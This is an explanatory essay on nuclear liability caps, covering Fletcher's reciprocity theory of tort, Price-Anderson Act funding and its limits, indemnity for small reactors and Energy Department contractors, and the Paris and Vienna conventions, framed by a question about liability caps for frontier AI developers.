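# Liability caps and state underwriting of nuclear power, and whether a cap for AI developers would concede that their risk is nonreciprocal

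## Reciprocal and nonreciprocal risk, and why reactors raised a liability problem

Nuclear liability law determines who pays, and how much, when a reactor accident harms people outside the plant. Its most unusual feature is the liability cap, a legal maximum on what the operator, or the whole industry, must pay for one accident. The United States Congress adopted a cap in the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, and many other governments have caps too. Governments have often also promised public money for part of the damage. Victims or taxpayers bear the residual loss, which is the damage above the cap. Congress accepted these terms because private companies were unwilling to build reactors while a single accident could ruin them.

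Some writers now propose similar liability limits for frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. In both cases, the argument about fairness depends on a distinction from legal philosophy between risks that people impose on each other and risks that some people impose on others without being exposed to similar risks in return.

### Two ways to decide who pays

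George Fletcher's *Fairness and Utility in Tort Theory* (1972) drew the distinction for tort law, under which injured people claim damages from whoever hurt them. Common-law courts have two main rules for such claims. Under the negligence rule, an injurer pays only if he took less care than a reasonable person would have. Under strict liability, he pays for the harm he causes even if nobody can show he was careless. Fletcher thought the real contest in tort law was between two ways of judging a risk, which he called the paradigm of reciprocity and the paradigm of reasonableness, rather than between these two rules, as legal historians had usually described it.

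A court that follows the paradigm of reciprocity considers only the two parties and compares the risks they imposed on each other. The victim has a right to compensation if the risk that harmed him was nonreciprocal, meaning "greater in degree and different in order" from the risks he imposed in return. In Fletcher's simplest example, two planes in the same airspace expose each other to about the same risk of collision, so neither owner owes the other anything unless somebody flew carelessly. A plane also endangers the house below it, whose occupants pose no danger to the plane, so its owner pays for damage on the ground even if the pilot flew well.

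Ordinary drivers, like the two planes, expose each other to similar risks. If everybody drives, everybody has to put up with the usual accidents of driving. A careless driver adds danger beyond that shared level, and on this account he is liable because of the excess. Negligence and strict liability therefore rest on the same principle, applied to different background levels of risk.

The example closest to a nuclear plant is *Rylands v. Fletcher*, an English case decided by the House of Lords in 1868. A landowner had a reservoir built on his land, and the water broke through into an abandoned mine shaft and flooded the coal mine next door. Building the reservoir was lawful, and the landowner was not liable for the carelessness of the independent engineers and contractors, but the mine operator still won. The judges spoke of a "non-natural" use of land, which Fletcher (no relation to the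 mine operator) considered only a partial explanation. He argues that the landowner had brought the danger of flooding into mining country, where the neighbours were not used to it and posed no comparable danger in return. In textile country, full of mills and dams, every owner would have posed the same danger to the others, and he thinks the case would have gone the other way.

Under the paradigm of reasonableness, a court weighs the costs and benefits of a risk to the whole community. If the benefits are larger, the risk was reasonable and the victim bears his own loss. For example, if streetcars occasionally jump the tracks but better rails would raise fares a great deal, it may be cheaper for the city to accept a few accidents, and a person hit by a streetcar then gets nothing. Fletcher traces this approach to the middle of the nineteenth century and concedes that it still dominated American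 courts when he wrote. He wondered why streetcar passengers should prosper at the expense of an innocent bystander. In a later note on the article in *This Week's Citation Classic*, Fletcher (1986) described reciprocity as a Kantian principle, concerned with the rights of the parties, and reasonableness as a utilitarian one.

In many cases the two approaches give the same answer. They part where a useful activity endangers outsiders who take no part in it.

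### Why a lawful and useful activity can still owe compensation

Fletcher's underlying principle is that everyone has a right to roughly the same security from risk. Under this principle, nobody can claim damages for the background dangers that members of a community all impose on one another, but someone harmed by an additional danger can claim from whoever created it. The damages substitute for the security that other people enjoy and the victim lost.

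It does not follow that the activity was wrong or that a court should stop it, because a society may have good reason to let some people impose greater risks than others do. Fletcher gives the example of a ship's captain who kept his vessel tied to another man's dock through a two-day storm. Putting to sea would have been foolhardy, and the Minnesota court that heard the case in 1910 agreed that the captain had acted prudently. It still made the shipowner pay $500 for the damage to the dock. Fletcher describes damages as a way of "taxing, but not prohibiting" useful activities.

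Fletcher considers in a footnote what should happen if the tax is so heavy that the activity stops. The footnote probably matters more for nuclear law than anything in the main text. If a duty to compensate would have an undesirable economic effect on the defendant, he writes, the just course is to subsidise the defendant or set up a public compensation scheme, not to deny compensation. This fits the separation he makes throughout the article between the victim's right to recover and the question of who ought to pay. For example, a cab driver who leaps from his moving cab to escape a gunman may be excused from paying the pedestrians he endangers. They were still victims of a nonreciprocal risk, and Fletcher suggests that people in their position might deserve priority in a social insurance scheme.

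Present American law contains something close to Fletcher's test. The American Law Institute, a body of judges, lawyers and scholars, wrote the Restatement (Third) of Torts to summarise the common law for courts. Its section on abnormally dangerous activities, which Lewis & Clark Law School sets out for its students, imposes strict liability when an activity both creates a foreseeable and highly significant risk even if everyone takes reasonable care and is not in common use. The second condition has much the same effect as a reciprocity test, since an activity with few participants usually endangers people who do not endanger others in that way. Simons (2009), in *The Restatement (Third) of Torts and Traditional Strict Liability*, found nonreciprocal risk among six reasons the drafters gave for their rules, some about fairness and some about incentives. So a lawyer can favour strict liability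 for reactors without accepting Fletcher's theory.

### A reactor and its neighbours

Fletcher never mentions nuclear power in his article or its 132 notes, so applying his test to a reactor extends his argument. His list of modern nonreciprocal risks consists of motoring, aircraft overflights, air pollution, oil spills and sonic booms. Pelzer later cited the article in *Nuclear Accidents*, in a chapter on reparation for nuclear damage.

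*Nuclear Power* (Green, 1973) describes the danger of reactors. Green helped draft the 1954 law that opened the field to private companies when he was an attorney at the Atomic Energy Commission, the federal agency then in charge of nuclear energy. As a reactor runs, radioactive fission products build up in its fuel, and they can cause a catastrophe only if they escape. By weight they are between a million and a billion times as toxic as any other material known to industry, so a release could do enormous damage. The extent of the damage depends on the quantity that escapes, the weather, and the number of people living downwind.

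A household a few miles away imposes no comparable risk on the reactor's owner. Its members drive, keep dogs and light fires, but none of that could contaminate a district for years. Two neighboring reactors would endanger each other about equally, like the two aircraft, but a reactor beside a town imposes a risk that the town does not return, like the aircraft above the house.

Everyone in the industry said that a serious accident was extremely unlikely. If the degree of a risk means its size multiplied by its probability, a reactor's risk might therefore be no greater than the sum of the small dangers its neighbours create for other people every day. Fletcher gives no formula for comparing risks. He admits that deciding when two risks are of the same kind is a matter of judgment, and asks whether the risks created by a driver and a cyclist really offset each other. For reactors, the difference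 in kind seems to matter more than the difference in degree, because long-term contamination of land is unlike the harm that private people do to one another, even if the average harm is no greater.

Only risks count under this test, so it also doesn't help the operator that the neighbours buy the electricity. Simons lists unequal benefit as a separate ground for strict liability, and critics such as Slavny (2024), in *Nonreciprocity and the Moral Basis of Liability to Compensate*, think the distribution of benefits should override reciprocity altogether.

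The choice between strict liability and negligence also matters in practice, because a neighbour who had to prove carelessness after a meltdown might find that the accident had destroyed the evidence. Green points out that only a minority of American states accepted strict liability when he wrote, so in many places victims could have lost their cases for lack of proof, whether or not the operator could pay.

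### What an insurer can promise

A business usually protects itself against large claims by buying liability insurance, which pays the damages it owes to others. Suppose each of a thousand factories has a one-in-a-thousand chance every year of a fire that costs its neighbours $10 million. Together, the factories will average one such fire a year. An insurer that charges each factory somewhat more than $10,000 a year can expect to cover the damages and make a profit, and each owner replaces an uncertain and possibly ruinous bill with a fixed one.

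This depends on the insurer having some idea of how often losses occur, and on no single loss being larger than the insurer can pay. An insurer pays claims from its premiums and capital. If it promised unlimited cover for a handful of reactors, one accident could use up many decades of premiums and then the capital that backs all its other policies. Insurers therefore limit what a policy will pay.

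Reactors failed on both counts. According to Green, insurers had no experience with them, and the possible damages were many orders of magnitude beyond the industry's capacity. In 1956 and 1957 American insurers offered to pool between $50 million and $65 million of cover for a reactor. They said this was four times as much as any American industrial plant had previously been able to buy, and requests for more than $10 million were very rare. In 1957 the Brookhaven National Laboratory estimated for the Atomic Energy Commission that the worst accident could kill 3,400 people, injure 43,000 and cause $7 billion of property damage. The $60 million of insurance available that year would have covered less than one per cent of that property damage.

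Green says experts regarded the assumptions behind the Brookhaven number as not credible. But an insurer needs some number to price a policy, and the other estimates were no better. At a hearing in 1956, Senator Clinton Anderson, chairman of the congressional committee on atomic energy, mentioned an estimate of $5 billion whose sponsors would not put their names to it. He called it "a composite of a hundred guesses". The chairman of Commonwealth Edison, a Chicago utility, told the committee he had not found one expert who would say the hazard could be ignored. A vice president of Westinghouse, which built reactors, could not rule out "a great enough fool aided by a great enough conspiracy of circumstances".

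Green argues from this, against the industry, that insurers' willingness to provide cover is probably the best objective measure of how much risk a society accepts. Insurers ordinarily raise their limits step by step as they gain experience, he says, and a dangerous technology can grow no faster than they allow. He admits that he has little authority for this beyond what he takes to be sound economic logic, and he accepts that governments do not leave every technology to the market. He also notes that many of the companies that demanded protection for reactors took on very hazardous government contracts without it. The lack of insurance was a real obstacle, but perhaps less absolute than the companies claimed.

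### When the company cannot pay

Without a cap, a reactor operator would legally owe the full damage, but it could pay only what its insurance and assets covered. Shavell's *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986) is the standard analysis of injurers who are judgment-proof, meaning unable to pay in full the damages they owe. One of its examples is an electric utility with $100 million in assets that is considering building a nuclear plant that could cause billions of dollars in losses.

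Suppose the accident has probability *p* and would cause a loss *L*, and the company owns assets *y*, which are smaller than *L*. The expected harm is *p* × *L*, but a company without insurance expects to pay only *p* × *y*. If the loss would be $2 billion, Shavell's utility expects to pay only a twentieth of the expected harm. It may therefore build a plant it shouldn't, or spend too little on safety after building one.

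It also has less reason to insure. Shavell imagines someone with $30,000 who might cause $100,000 of harm. Seven-tenths of the premium for full cover would pay for losses that this person would never have borne. In his model, people who dislike risk buy no insurance if their assets are below a certain level, and people who are indifferent to risk buy none if their assets are less than the harm they might cause. Logue, in *Solving the Judgment-Proof Problem*, concludes that such injurers defeat two aims of tort law, deterring careless behaviour and compensating victims.

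Reactor owners are not the only ones who could cause more damage than they could pay for. Solomon, Whipple and Okrent (1978), in *More on Insurance and Catastrophic Events*, estimated the damage at $25 billion for a massive reactor accident, $20.3 billion for a large aircraft crashing into a packed stadium, and $25.5 billion for a chemical or gas explosion that spread into a city. They judged a burst dam the most likely of all to exceed what anyone could pay. In each case, victims could recover no more than the responsible party's insurance and assets, even without a statutory cap. These figures are rough. The probabilities are partly guesses, the information on insurance came from off-the-record conversations, and Whipple worked for the electricity industry's research institute, which had an interest in showing that reactors were not exceptional. The main point still holds, because it requires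 only that the loss exceed what the responsible party can pay.

In Dari Mattiacci (2003), an injurer can be judgment-proof either because it owns too little or because a liability cap limits what it owes. The two may look alike to victims, but they are very different for the company. In a bankruptcy, the owners lose everything before victims go without full compensation, and this prospect frightened utilities and manufacturers with large, healthy businesses outside the nuclear field. Under a cap, the company can stay in business even when victims are not fully compensated.

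### Where the loss can fall

Somebody bears the damage from an accident, whatever the law says. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Theories of Tort Law* distinguishes the costs of misfortune that a community shares through its taxes from those that stay with the victim or pass to some other particular person. The damage from a reactor accident can therefore fall on taxpayers, the victims, or another particular party.

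The operator can bear the loss out of its insurance and assets, and so ultimately at the expense of its shareholders and customers. The taxpayer can bear it, either because the government promised beforehand to pay a share of the damages or because legislators vote for relief afterward. Green observes that American disaster relief has generally been late and incomplete. Whatever neither of them pays stays with the victim, who may or may not be insured. Fletcher's footnote allows the loss from a nonreciprocal risk to rest with the operator or the taxpayer, but not with the victim.

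## How the Price-Anderson Act divides the cost of an accident

The Price-Anderson Act divides the loss from a reactor accident among operators, taxpayers and victims, but their shares have changed a great deal. In 1957 Congress required a small amount of private insurance and promised much more federal money on top of it. Victims bore any loss above the liability cap unless a later Congress helped them. Congress has since moved the federal share onto the owners of large reactors and raised the cap, but it has never named anyone to pay for damage above it.

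### Why Congress acted in 1957

Congress expected nuclear power to remain a government monopoly when it passed its first atomic energy law in 1946. In 1954 it let private companies build and own reactors under federal licence. A group of companies developed an experimental plant, but the industry soon saw that the profits were uncertain and the risks substantial. At hearings in 1956, spokesmen told Congress that their companies would have to leave the field unless it limited their liability. The U.S. Supreme Court cited nine passages of such testimony in 1978, when it upheld the Price-Anderson Act against a challenge from people living near two planned plants.

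The Atomic Energy Commission's own damage study, *Theoretical Possibilities and Consequences of Major Accidents in Large Nuclear Power Plants*, made the worry hard to dismiss. This Brookhaven study, usually called WASH-740 after its report number, calculated the effects of the worst possible accidents at a typical reactor producing 500 megawatts of heat. Its worst case was $7 billion in property damage.

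The worst case would happen only if a reactor suddenly lost its cooling water and then both its emergency cooling system and its containment structure failed. According to the American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*, the commission polled experts and put the chance at around one in a million per reactor per year. It admitted that "no one knows now or will ever know" exactly how low the probability was.

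If each reactor had a one-in-a-million chance of this kind of accident each year, the property damage averaged only $7,000 per reactor per year, which any utility could have paid. The companies were frightened because a single accident could cost them $7 billion and nobody could show that the estimated probability was correct.

In 1964 the congressional committee on atomic energy asked for an update of the estimates. Brookhaven's new figures were worse because reactors had become larger and produced more fission products. The Environment & Society Portal's *The Brookhaven Report (WASH-740)* gives the updated worst case as 45,000 deaths, 100,000 injuries and $17 billion of property damage.

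The Act, which became law on September 2, 1957, was meant to protect the public and encourage the industry. Each reactor owner had to buy as much liability insurance as private companies would sell, which was then about $60 million. The federal government promised by law to pay up to the next $500 million in damages that the owner would otherwise owe, an arrangement called a state indemnity. Nobody owed anything beyond $560 million, which was eight per cent of the property damage in WASH-740's worst case.

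The protection extends beyond the reactor's owner. *Position Statement #54* from the American Nuclear Society, a professional body that supports the Act, describes the cover as "omnibus". A company that might be liable for an accident because it made a faulty valve has the same protection as the owner. Suppliers who would otherwise have stayed out of the industry could therefore take part. Victims also benefit because they can bring one claim against the owner instead of working out which of a dozen companies to sue.

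### How the federal share shrank

Congress renewed the Act in 1966, shortly before it was due to expire, and kept the cap at $560 million. The next renewal, in 1975, changed who would pay. The U.S. Congress' *Public Law 94-197* (1975) states its purpose as the "phaseout of governmental indemnity". Congress replaced the federal money with retrospective premiums, which reactor owners pay only after an accident. If an accident anywhere in the industry had exceeded the private insurance, every owner would have owed between $2 million and $5 million.

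By 1978 insurers were offering $140 million. The country's 63 private operating plants added $315 million, at $5 million each. The federal government covered the remaining $105 million, and another 21 reactors would have replaced that share without a further vote in Congress. The change left the total available to victims at $560 million, which was worth less than half as much as in 1957 because consumer prices had more than doubled.

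Congress later raised the cap by making the retrospective premiums much larger. *The Price-Anderson Act* (Arceneaux, Archibald and colleagues, 2021), a report prepared for the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, traces the further increases since 1988.

The Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025) sets out the present amounts for reactors with an electrical capacity of at least 100 megawatts, a class that includes every commercial reactor now running in the United States. The owner must carry $500 million of private insurance for each site. If the damage exceeds that, every owner owes up to $158 million per reactor. A surcharge of up to 5 per cent applies if a court finds that claims may exceed even this sum, and it brings the maximum to $165.9 million. With 95 reactors in the scheme, the cap is

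$500 million + (95 × $165.9 million) ≈ $16.3 billion.

The 95 reactors are the 94 now operating and San Onofre Unit 1, which no longer runs but still takes part, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*.

| | 1957 | 1978 | Now, large reactors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private insurance | $60 million (11%) | $140 million (25%) | $500 million (3%) |
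| Reactor owners' retrospective premiums | none | $315 million (56%) | $15.8 billion (97%) |
| Federal government | $500 million (89%) | $105 million (19%) | none |
| Cap | $560 million | $560 million | $16.3 billion |
| Who must pay above the cap | nobody named | nobody named | nobody named |

The private insurance comes from a single pool, American Nuclear Insurers. Its members keep about two-thirds of the exposure on each policy and pass the rest to reinsurers and to Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited. An average site paid about $1.5 million for this cover in 2025. The $60 million that insurers provided in 1957 would be worth nearly $700 million today, so in real terms they now provide rather less cover per reactor site than they did when they had no experience with reactors. Green expected insurers to raise their limits as they gained experience, but nuclear insurers have barely done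 so, and the increase in the cap has come from the owners.

The size of the cap therefore depends on how many reactors contribute to it, and isn't directly tied to the damage an accident might do. The Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear Energy* (2026) counts thirteen American reactors that closed for good between 2013 and April 2022. At present rates, the cap falls by about $2.2 billion when thirteen such reactors leave the scheme. Two new reactors in Georgia have since started commercial operation, and owners plan to restart three of the closed ones, which would raise the cap again. Congress also requires an adjustment for inflation every five years, most recently in 2023.

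### Claims, defences and the damage above the cap

The 1957 Act provided funds but left liability to the states, whose rules differed. In 1966 Congress in effect required the owner and everyone else protected by the Act to waive in advance most of their legal defences for an "extraordinary nuclear occurrence", broadly a severe release of radiation. In such a case, an owner can no longer defeat a claim by proving that it ran the plant with reasonable care.

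The result is close to strict liability. According to the Supreme Court, Congress wanted a common national standard and chose a waiver because it interfered less with state law than a federal liability rule would have. Claimants still have to show that radiation caused their injury, which is difficult for an illness such as cancer that has many other causes. Arceneaux and colleagues discuss relaxing that requirement as one of the legal questions the Act still raises.

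*Public Law 89-645* (U.S. Congress, 1966) allows victims to receive emergency payments without giving up the rest of their claims, and a payment does not count as an admission of liability. Lawsuits go to the federal district court for the area where the accident happened. Before payments can exceed 15 per cent of the available money, that court must approve a plan that sets priorities among the claims, so that the first people to sue do not use up the fund.

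Since 1975 the Act has promised that Congress will review any accident whose damages exceed the cap and take "whatever action is deemed necessary and appropriate" to protect the public. The Supreme Court gave weight to this promise when it upheld the Act. But the Congress in office after the accident would decide what was necessary. The Act does not specify an amount, and the Congressional Research Service points out that it does not specify a source of funds either. Legislators could vote for federal money, look for money elsewhere, or decide that the victims had received enough.

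Households can't cover the gap with their own insurance, because all American property and liability policies exclude nuclear accidents, on the grounds that the Act already covers them. A family whose house is in a contaminated area can therefore claim compensation from the fund, but depends on Congress for any losses it doesn't cover.

### A $100 billion accident

Suppose an accident at one reactor causes $100 billion of damage outside the plant. The site's insurers pay the first $500 million, and the owners of the 95 reactors then owe $15.8 billion between them. The total is $16.3 billion, which leaves about $84 billion above the cap. If Congress did nothing and the court divided the money in proportion to losses, each victim would recover about 16 cents on the dollar. They might get a little less, because some of the cost of handling and defending claims comes out of the same fund.

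The owner of the damaged reactor pays the same retrospective premium as other reactor owners, up to $165.9 million for each reactor it owns. The premium for the failed reactor is less than 0.2 per cent of the damage. The owner also loses the plant and has to clean up the site. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission requires it to carry at least $1.06 billion of separate insurance for the cleanup, none of which is meant to compensate the neighbours.

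Victims would also have to wait. The regulations in the eCFR's *Title 10* (2026), the online edition of the federal code, limit what an owner must pay for one accident to $24.7 million per reactor in any calendar year. All 95 reactors together therefore bring in at most $2.3 billion a year, and the full contribution takes

$165.9 million ÷ $24.7 million a year ≈ 6.7 years.

The insurance and the premiums would have supplied about $2.8 billion after the first year, less than 3 per cent of the damage, and about $7.5 billion after three years. The last payments would arrive in the seventh year. Congress set the yearly limit to protect the owners' finances, but the limit delays compensation unless somebody advances the money.

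The one remaining role for federal money is to cover owners that fail to pay their premiums. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission can pay in an owner's place and recover the sum afterward. It then has a lien on all the company's property and can suspend or terminate the operating licence. Each owner must also show every year that it could pay, for example with a letter of credit or with accounts showing that it could raise the cash within three months. Taxpayers therefore bear some risk that owners will default, but no share of the damages themselves. This risk may be larger than the accounts suggest, because a very bad accident could lead regulators to shut down similar reactors just when their owners needed income to pay the premiums.

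A bill of $100 billion is higher than American reactor owners expect. They submit analyses of severe accidents when they apply to renew their licences, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission collected some of the results for Congress in 2021. The American Nuclear Society reports that the estimates of economic cost outside the plant ran from $6.05 billion to $56.8 billion. The owners have an interest in low estimates, but even their highest is about three and a half times the cap. WASH-740's figure of $7 billion is higher still, at roughly $80 billion in today's prices, and the Congressional Research Service cites media reports that damage to the public from the 2011 Fukushima accident exceeded $90 billion.

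The American cap would be higher for an accident like Fukushima, which involved three reactors. The Congressional Research Service calculates that three simultaneous releases at one site would raise the limit to $47.8 billion, because owners would owe the retrospective premium three times. That comes to nearly $500 million for each reactor in the country. Of the same $100 billion in damage, about $52 billion would then exceed the cap. Owners would also have to pay faster, up to about $74 million per reactor per year, because the yearly limit applies to each incident separately.

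This calculation assumes that three releases count as three separate incidents. In the 1975 amendment, Congress defined a nuclear incident as "any occurrence" that causes the harm. An owner's lawyers could argue that an earthquake that disables three reactors on one site is a single occurrence. If they won, the limit for the whole disaster would go back to $16.3 billion.

### What insurers paid after Three Mile Island

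The Act has had only one prominent test. On March 28, 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down, which led to more claims than any other accident in the Act's history. The insurers' representatives reached Harrisburg, the state capital, the next day and opened an office two days later. The governor recommended that pregnant women and families with young children leave the area, and the insurers advanced living expenses to people who left. By April 2 they had given money to 2,400 people. According to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the insurers asked families to return whatever they did not spend, and families returned several thousand dollars.

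These early payments came to about $1.2 million for 3,170 evacuation claimants and another $92,000 for 636 people who had lost wages. In September 1981 the insurers agreed to settle lawsuits by paying $20 million for economic losses within 25 miles of the plant and $5 million for a public health fund. Litigation continued until 2003, and the accident cost the insurers about $71 million in all. The American Nuclear Society divides the payments up to 1997 into $42 million of settlements and $28 million of expenses, so about two-fifths of that money went to expenses rather than to claimants.

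The insurers had $140 million available in 1979 and used only about half of it. No accident has exhausted the private insurance, so no reactor owner has had to pay a retrospective premium. Between 1957 and 2018, the nuclear insurance pools paid about $522 million on all their policies, including some that the Act does not require. The Three Mile Island payments are good evidence that insurers can get modest sums to frightened people within days, but much weaker evidence about an accident a thousand times as expensive, where nearly all the money would have to come from the owners of other reactors over several years.

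### Where federal indemnity survives

The government still promises to pay damages for two groups, small reactors and the contractors who run nuclear facilities for the Department of Energy.

A reactor with an electrical capacity below 100 megawatts is outside the system of retrospective premiums. Its owner carries private insurance in an amount that depends on the reactor's power and on how many people live nearby. For all but the smallest reactors, the rule is

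cover = $185 × thermal power in kilowatts × population factor,

where the population factor runs from 1 in thinly settled country to 2 near large populations. A reactor producing 200 megawatts of heat would need $37 million of cover in a remote place and $74 million beside a city. The rule allows no result below $4.5 million or above $74 million. The federal government pays for damage beyond the insurance, up to $500 million, and total liability cannot exceed $560 million.

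This is the 1957 arrangement with the same dollar cap, which is now worth less than a tenth of its original value. If a small reactor carries the full $74 million of insurance, the government's share is $486 million, or 87 per cent of the covered damage. A smaller reactor holds less radioactive material, which is a good reason to require less cover, but the dividing line depends on the size of each reactor, and a plant may have several. NuScale has designed a plant with up to six 77-megawatt reactors in a single pool of water, for a total of 462 megawatts. One policy of up to $74 million would cover all six, and the cap would be $560 million. TerraPower, which received a federal construction permit in March 2026, plans a single 345-megawatt reactor in Wyoming. Its plant would be smaller than NuScale's, but the cap for an accident there would be about 29 times as high.

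Congress made a different concession for reactors between 100 and 300 megawatts. Several of them on one site count as a single reactor when the owner's retrospective premium is calculated, if their combined capacity is no more than 1,300 megawatts. The owner of six 120-megawatt reactors on one site would owe at most $165.9 million after an accident elsewhere, while the owner of six large reactors could owe almost $1 billion. The full fund would still be available to victims of an accident at one of the smaller reactors.

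The distinction is becoming more important because several companies want to build reactors below the 100-megawatt threshold. The Congressional Research Service lists an 80-megawatt design from X-energy for a site in Texas and a 75-megawatt one from Oklo in Idaho. NuScale's first project was canceled in 2023, but regulators approved the company's design in May 2025.

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission has studied higher cover for small reactors, but its recent rule changes have not raised the amounts. In March 2026 it extended the insurance rules to reactors licensed under a new set of regulations, and in August the required cover still ranged from $4.5 million to $74 million. On May 1 it proposed another licensing route, for very small reactors, in the Federal Register (2026). The accompanying amendments would apply the existing insurance rules to these reactors without setting new amounts.

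Private cover may be hard to find even at these levels. Rispoli (2026) warns in *Insuring Small Modular Nuclear Reactors* that only a few specialised insurers sell it, that their capacity is limited, and that insurance could delay new plants more than reactor design does. Rispoli works for an insurance broker and recommends hiring one early, so the warning is probably partly a sales pitch. But utilities made much the same complaint to Congress in 1956.

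The government pays the full liability of the Energy Department's contractors. These companies and universities run the department's nuclear sites, including those that make or once made material for weapons. Their liability for an accident in the United States is capped at $16.6 billion, close to the cap for large commercial reactors, but the department may indemnify them for the whole amount, and they contribute no retrospective premiums. To give them some reason to be careful, the law allows the department to fine them for breaking safety rules, and employees and directors who knowingly and wilfully break those rules can face criminal charges. A nonprofit contractor's fines cannot exceed its management fee.

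The Department of Energy (2023) urged Congress to keep the department's own indemnity arrangement, arguing that it supports safe practice, is cost-effective and has no adequate alternative. Congress accepted the argument, and in March 2024 it extended the authority to indemnify both contractors and newly licensed reactors until the end of 2065. It also raised the indemnity for contractors' accidents abroad from $500 million to $2 billion.

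Expiry mattered to companies planning new reactors, since existing ones keep their protection for as long as they operate. The expiry dates also gave Congress a regular occasion to reconsider the terms, and Arceneaux and colleagues note that legislators reviewed and modified the Act each time they extended it. The 1966 and 1975 renewals each ran for little more than a decade, whereas this renewal adds 40 years.

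Some private reactors may soon move from the commercial rules to the contractors' rules. In April 2026 Senator Mike Lee, who chairs the Senate Energy and Natural Resources Committee, released a bill that would shift control of demonstration reactors from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to the Energy Department (Portuondo 2026, *Lee bill would give DOE broad authority over nuclear test reactors*). The text published by the committee would apply Price-Anderson's contractor provisions to activities that the department authorises and regulates. If Congress passed it, a company testing a 75-megawatt reactor under the department's supervision could have a federal indemnity of up to $16.6 billion, compared with at most $500 million for a company with an identical reactor and an ordinary commercial licence.

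## International conventions and the national laws built on them

The Price-Anderson Act determines who pays when an American reactor harms people in the United States. In Europe, many reactors are near a border, and national laws alone would have left it unclear whether people harmed in a neighboring country could claim compensation, from whom, and in which court. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) warned that without a treaty, the industry would face unforeseeable liability and governments would struggle to protect the public.

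West European governments signed the Paris Convention in 1960 and added the Brussels Supplementary Convention in 1963. The IAEA sponsored the Vienna Convention, open to countries anywhere, that same year. The Paris preamble, as printed in the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Convention on Third Party Liability in the Field of Nuclear Energy* (2021), has the same two aims as the American Act: to give victims "adequate and equitable compensation" and to ensure that the development of nuclear energy "is not thereby hindered".

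### The common design

Under the Paris and Vienna conventions, the operator is strictly liable. The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Exposé des Motifs of the Paris Convention* (2020), the member governments' official commentary on the revised treaty, gives the reasons. Reactors are unusually dangerous, and outsiders would have great difficulty proving carelessness in such a complicated technology. Operators can also take precautions, while potential victims "have no way of protecting themselves". Claimants must still prove that the accident caused their loss.

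The operator's liability is also exclusive. If a reactor vessel cracks because the manufacturer used bad steel, the victims can sue the operator or, in some countries, its insurer, but not the manufacturer. The operator usually can't recover its payments from the manufacturer either. The Paris Convention allows such recourse only when a contract expressly provides for it or when an individual caused the damage on purpose. In the second case, the operator can pursue only that individual, not his employer.

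Lawyers call this rule channelling. It goes further than American law, under which a valve maker may still be liable but has the same cover as the reactor's owner. The governments' main argument for channelling was that if victims could sue suppliers, every supplier would need a policy against the same accident, and insurers had too little capacity to sell them all one. Like the American arrangement, channelling also spares victims from working out whom to sue. These are good reasons to have one defendant and one policy, but weaker reasons to bar recourse, because an operator that had already paid the victims could still collect from a grossly careless manufacturer's own assets. Germany, Austria and Greece reserved the right to keep other parties liable, provided that the operator's insurance or public money covered them.

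Operators accepted strict and exclusive liability in return for limits on how much they could owe and how long victims had to claim. Both treaties originally gave victims ten years to sue, a serious restriction because radiation can cause cancers that appear decades later. The last revision of the Paris Convention gives victims thirty years to sue for injury or death, and ten for other losses.

Operators must carry insurance or other financial security. If the insurer fails or the policy falls short, the government of the country where the reactor stands must make up the difference, up to a limit. Victims are therefore protected against a judgment-proof operator only up to that limit.

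Under the Paris Convention, the courts of the country where the accident happened normally hear all the claims, and that country must choose a single court to hear them. Other member countries must enforce that court's judgments, and the country where the accident happened may not treat foreign claimants worse than its own citizens. This lets one court divide a fund that is too small to pay every claim in full. It also protects the industry from lawsuits in countries where juries award larger damages.

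The two treaties differ over natural disasters. Under the 1963 Vienna text, an operator owes nothing for an accident directly due to "a grave natural disaster of an exceptional character" unless national law provides otherwise, according to the Centre for International Law's *1963 Convention on Civil Liability for Nuclear Damage* (1963). The revised Paris text has no such exemption. Its operators must pay for accidents caused by earthquakes or terrorist attacks, and the main remaining exceptions are war and insurrection.

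The Vienna text also addresses how to count an accident involving several reactors, which American law leaves open. Events with the same origin are one incident, but the operator owes up to its cap for each installation involved. A government can avoid multiplying the cap by declaring all the reactors on a site a single installation.

The treaties do not cover some losses. According to the governments' commentary, fishermen who cannot sell contaminated fish may recover lost income if the court finds their interest direct enough, but a shop that sold them nets cannot. A hotel that loses guests because of a false alarm also gets nothing, since no radiation escaped.

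### The amounts then and now

The early text of the Paris Convention, which FCDO (1968) reproduces in the British treaty series, set the operator's maximum liability at 15 million units of account, a gold-based unit then worth one American dollar. A government could choose a higher or lower figure, but not less than 5 million. The standard maximum was less than 3 per cent of the $560 million then available under Price-Anderson.

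Governments agreed on much higher amounts in 2004, but these took effect only on January 1, 2022, as the OECD announced shortly beforehand. In Britain, the operator's cap rose that day from £140 million to €700 million (about £585 million), according to Dobson.

| | Original terms | Current terms |
|---|---|---|
| Paris: operator's liability | 15 million units of account, adjustable down to 5 million | at least €700 million |
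| Paris: time to sue | 10 years | 30 years for death and injury, 10 for other damage |
| Paris and Brussels: total | 120 million units of account | at least €1.5 billion |
| Vienna: lowest permitted cap | $5 million in gold value | 300 million SDR under the 1997 revision |
| 1997 supplementary convention | none | 300 million SDR from the host country, plus a joint fund |

An SDR, or special drawing right, is the International Monetary Fund's unit of account, worth roughly $1.37. The 300 million SDR that appears in several of these agreements is therefore about $410 million.

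The revised Paris Convention sets a minimum of €700 million for a nuclear operator's liability, whereas the original set a maximum. A member state may set a higher cap or none at all. It may also set a cap as low as €70 million for an installation that poses less danger, but it must then cover damage above that cap itself, up to €700 million.

The Vienna Convention's $5 million minimum is defined by the 1963 gold price of $35 an ounce, so it is really the value of about 143,000 ounces of gold. At $4,000 an ounce, that would be more than $570 million. Governments have not applied the minimum consistently. In the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Nuclear Operators' Third Party Liability Amounts and Financial Security Limits* (2026), Brazil applies the 1963 figure and asks operators for $235 million of security, while the Philippines lists $5 million. Countries that have adopted the 1997 revision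 no longer have this problem.

China belongs to none of the conventions. When the agency last updated the entry in 2011, China capped operators' liability at 300 million yuan, or roughly $40 million, with another 800 million yuan of public money above that.

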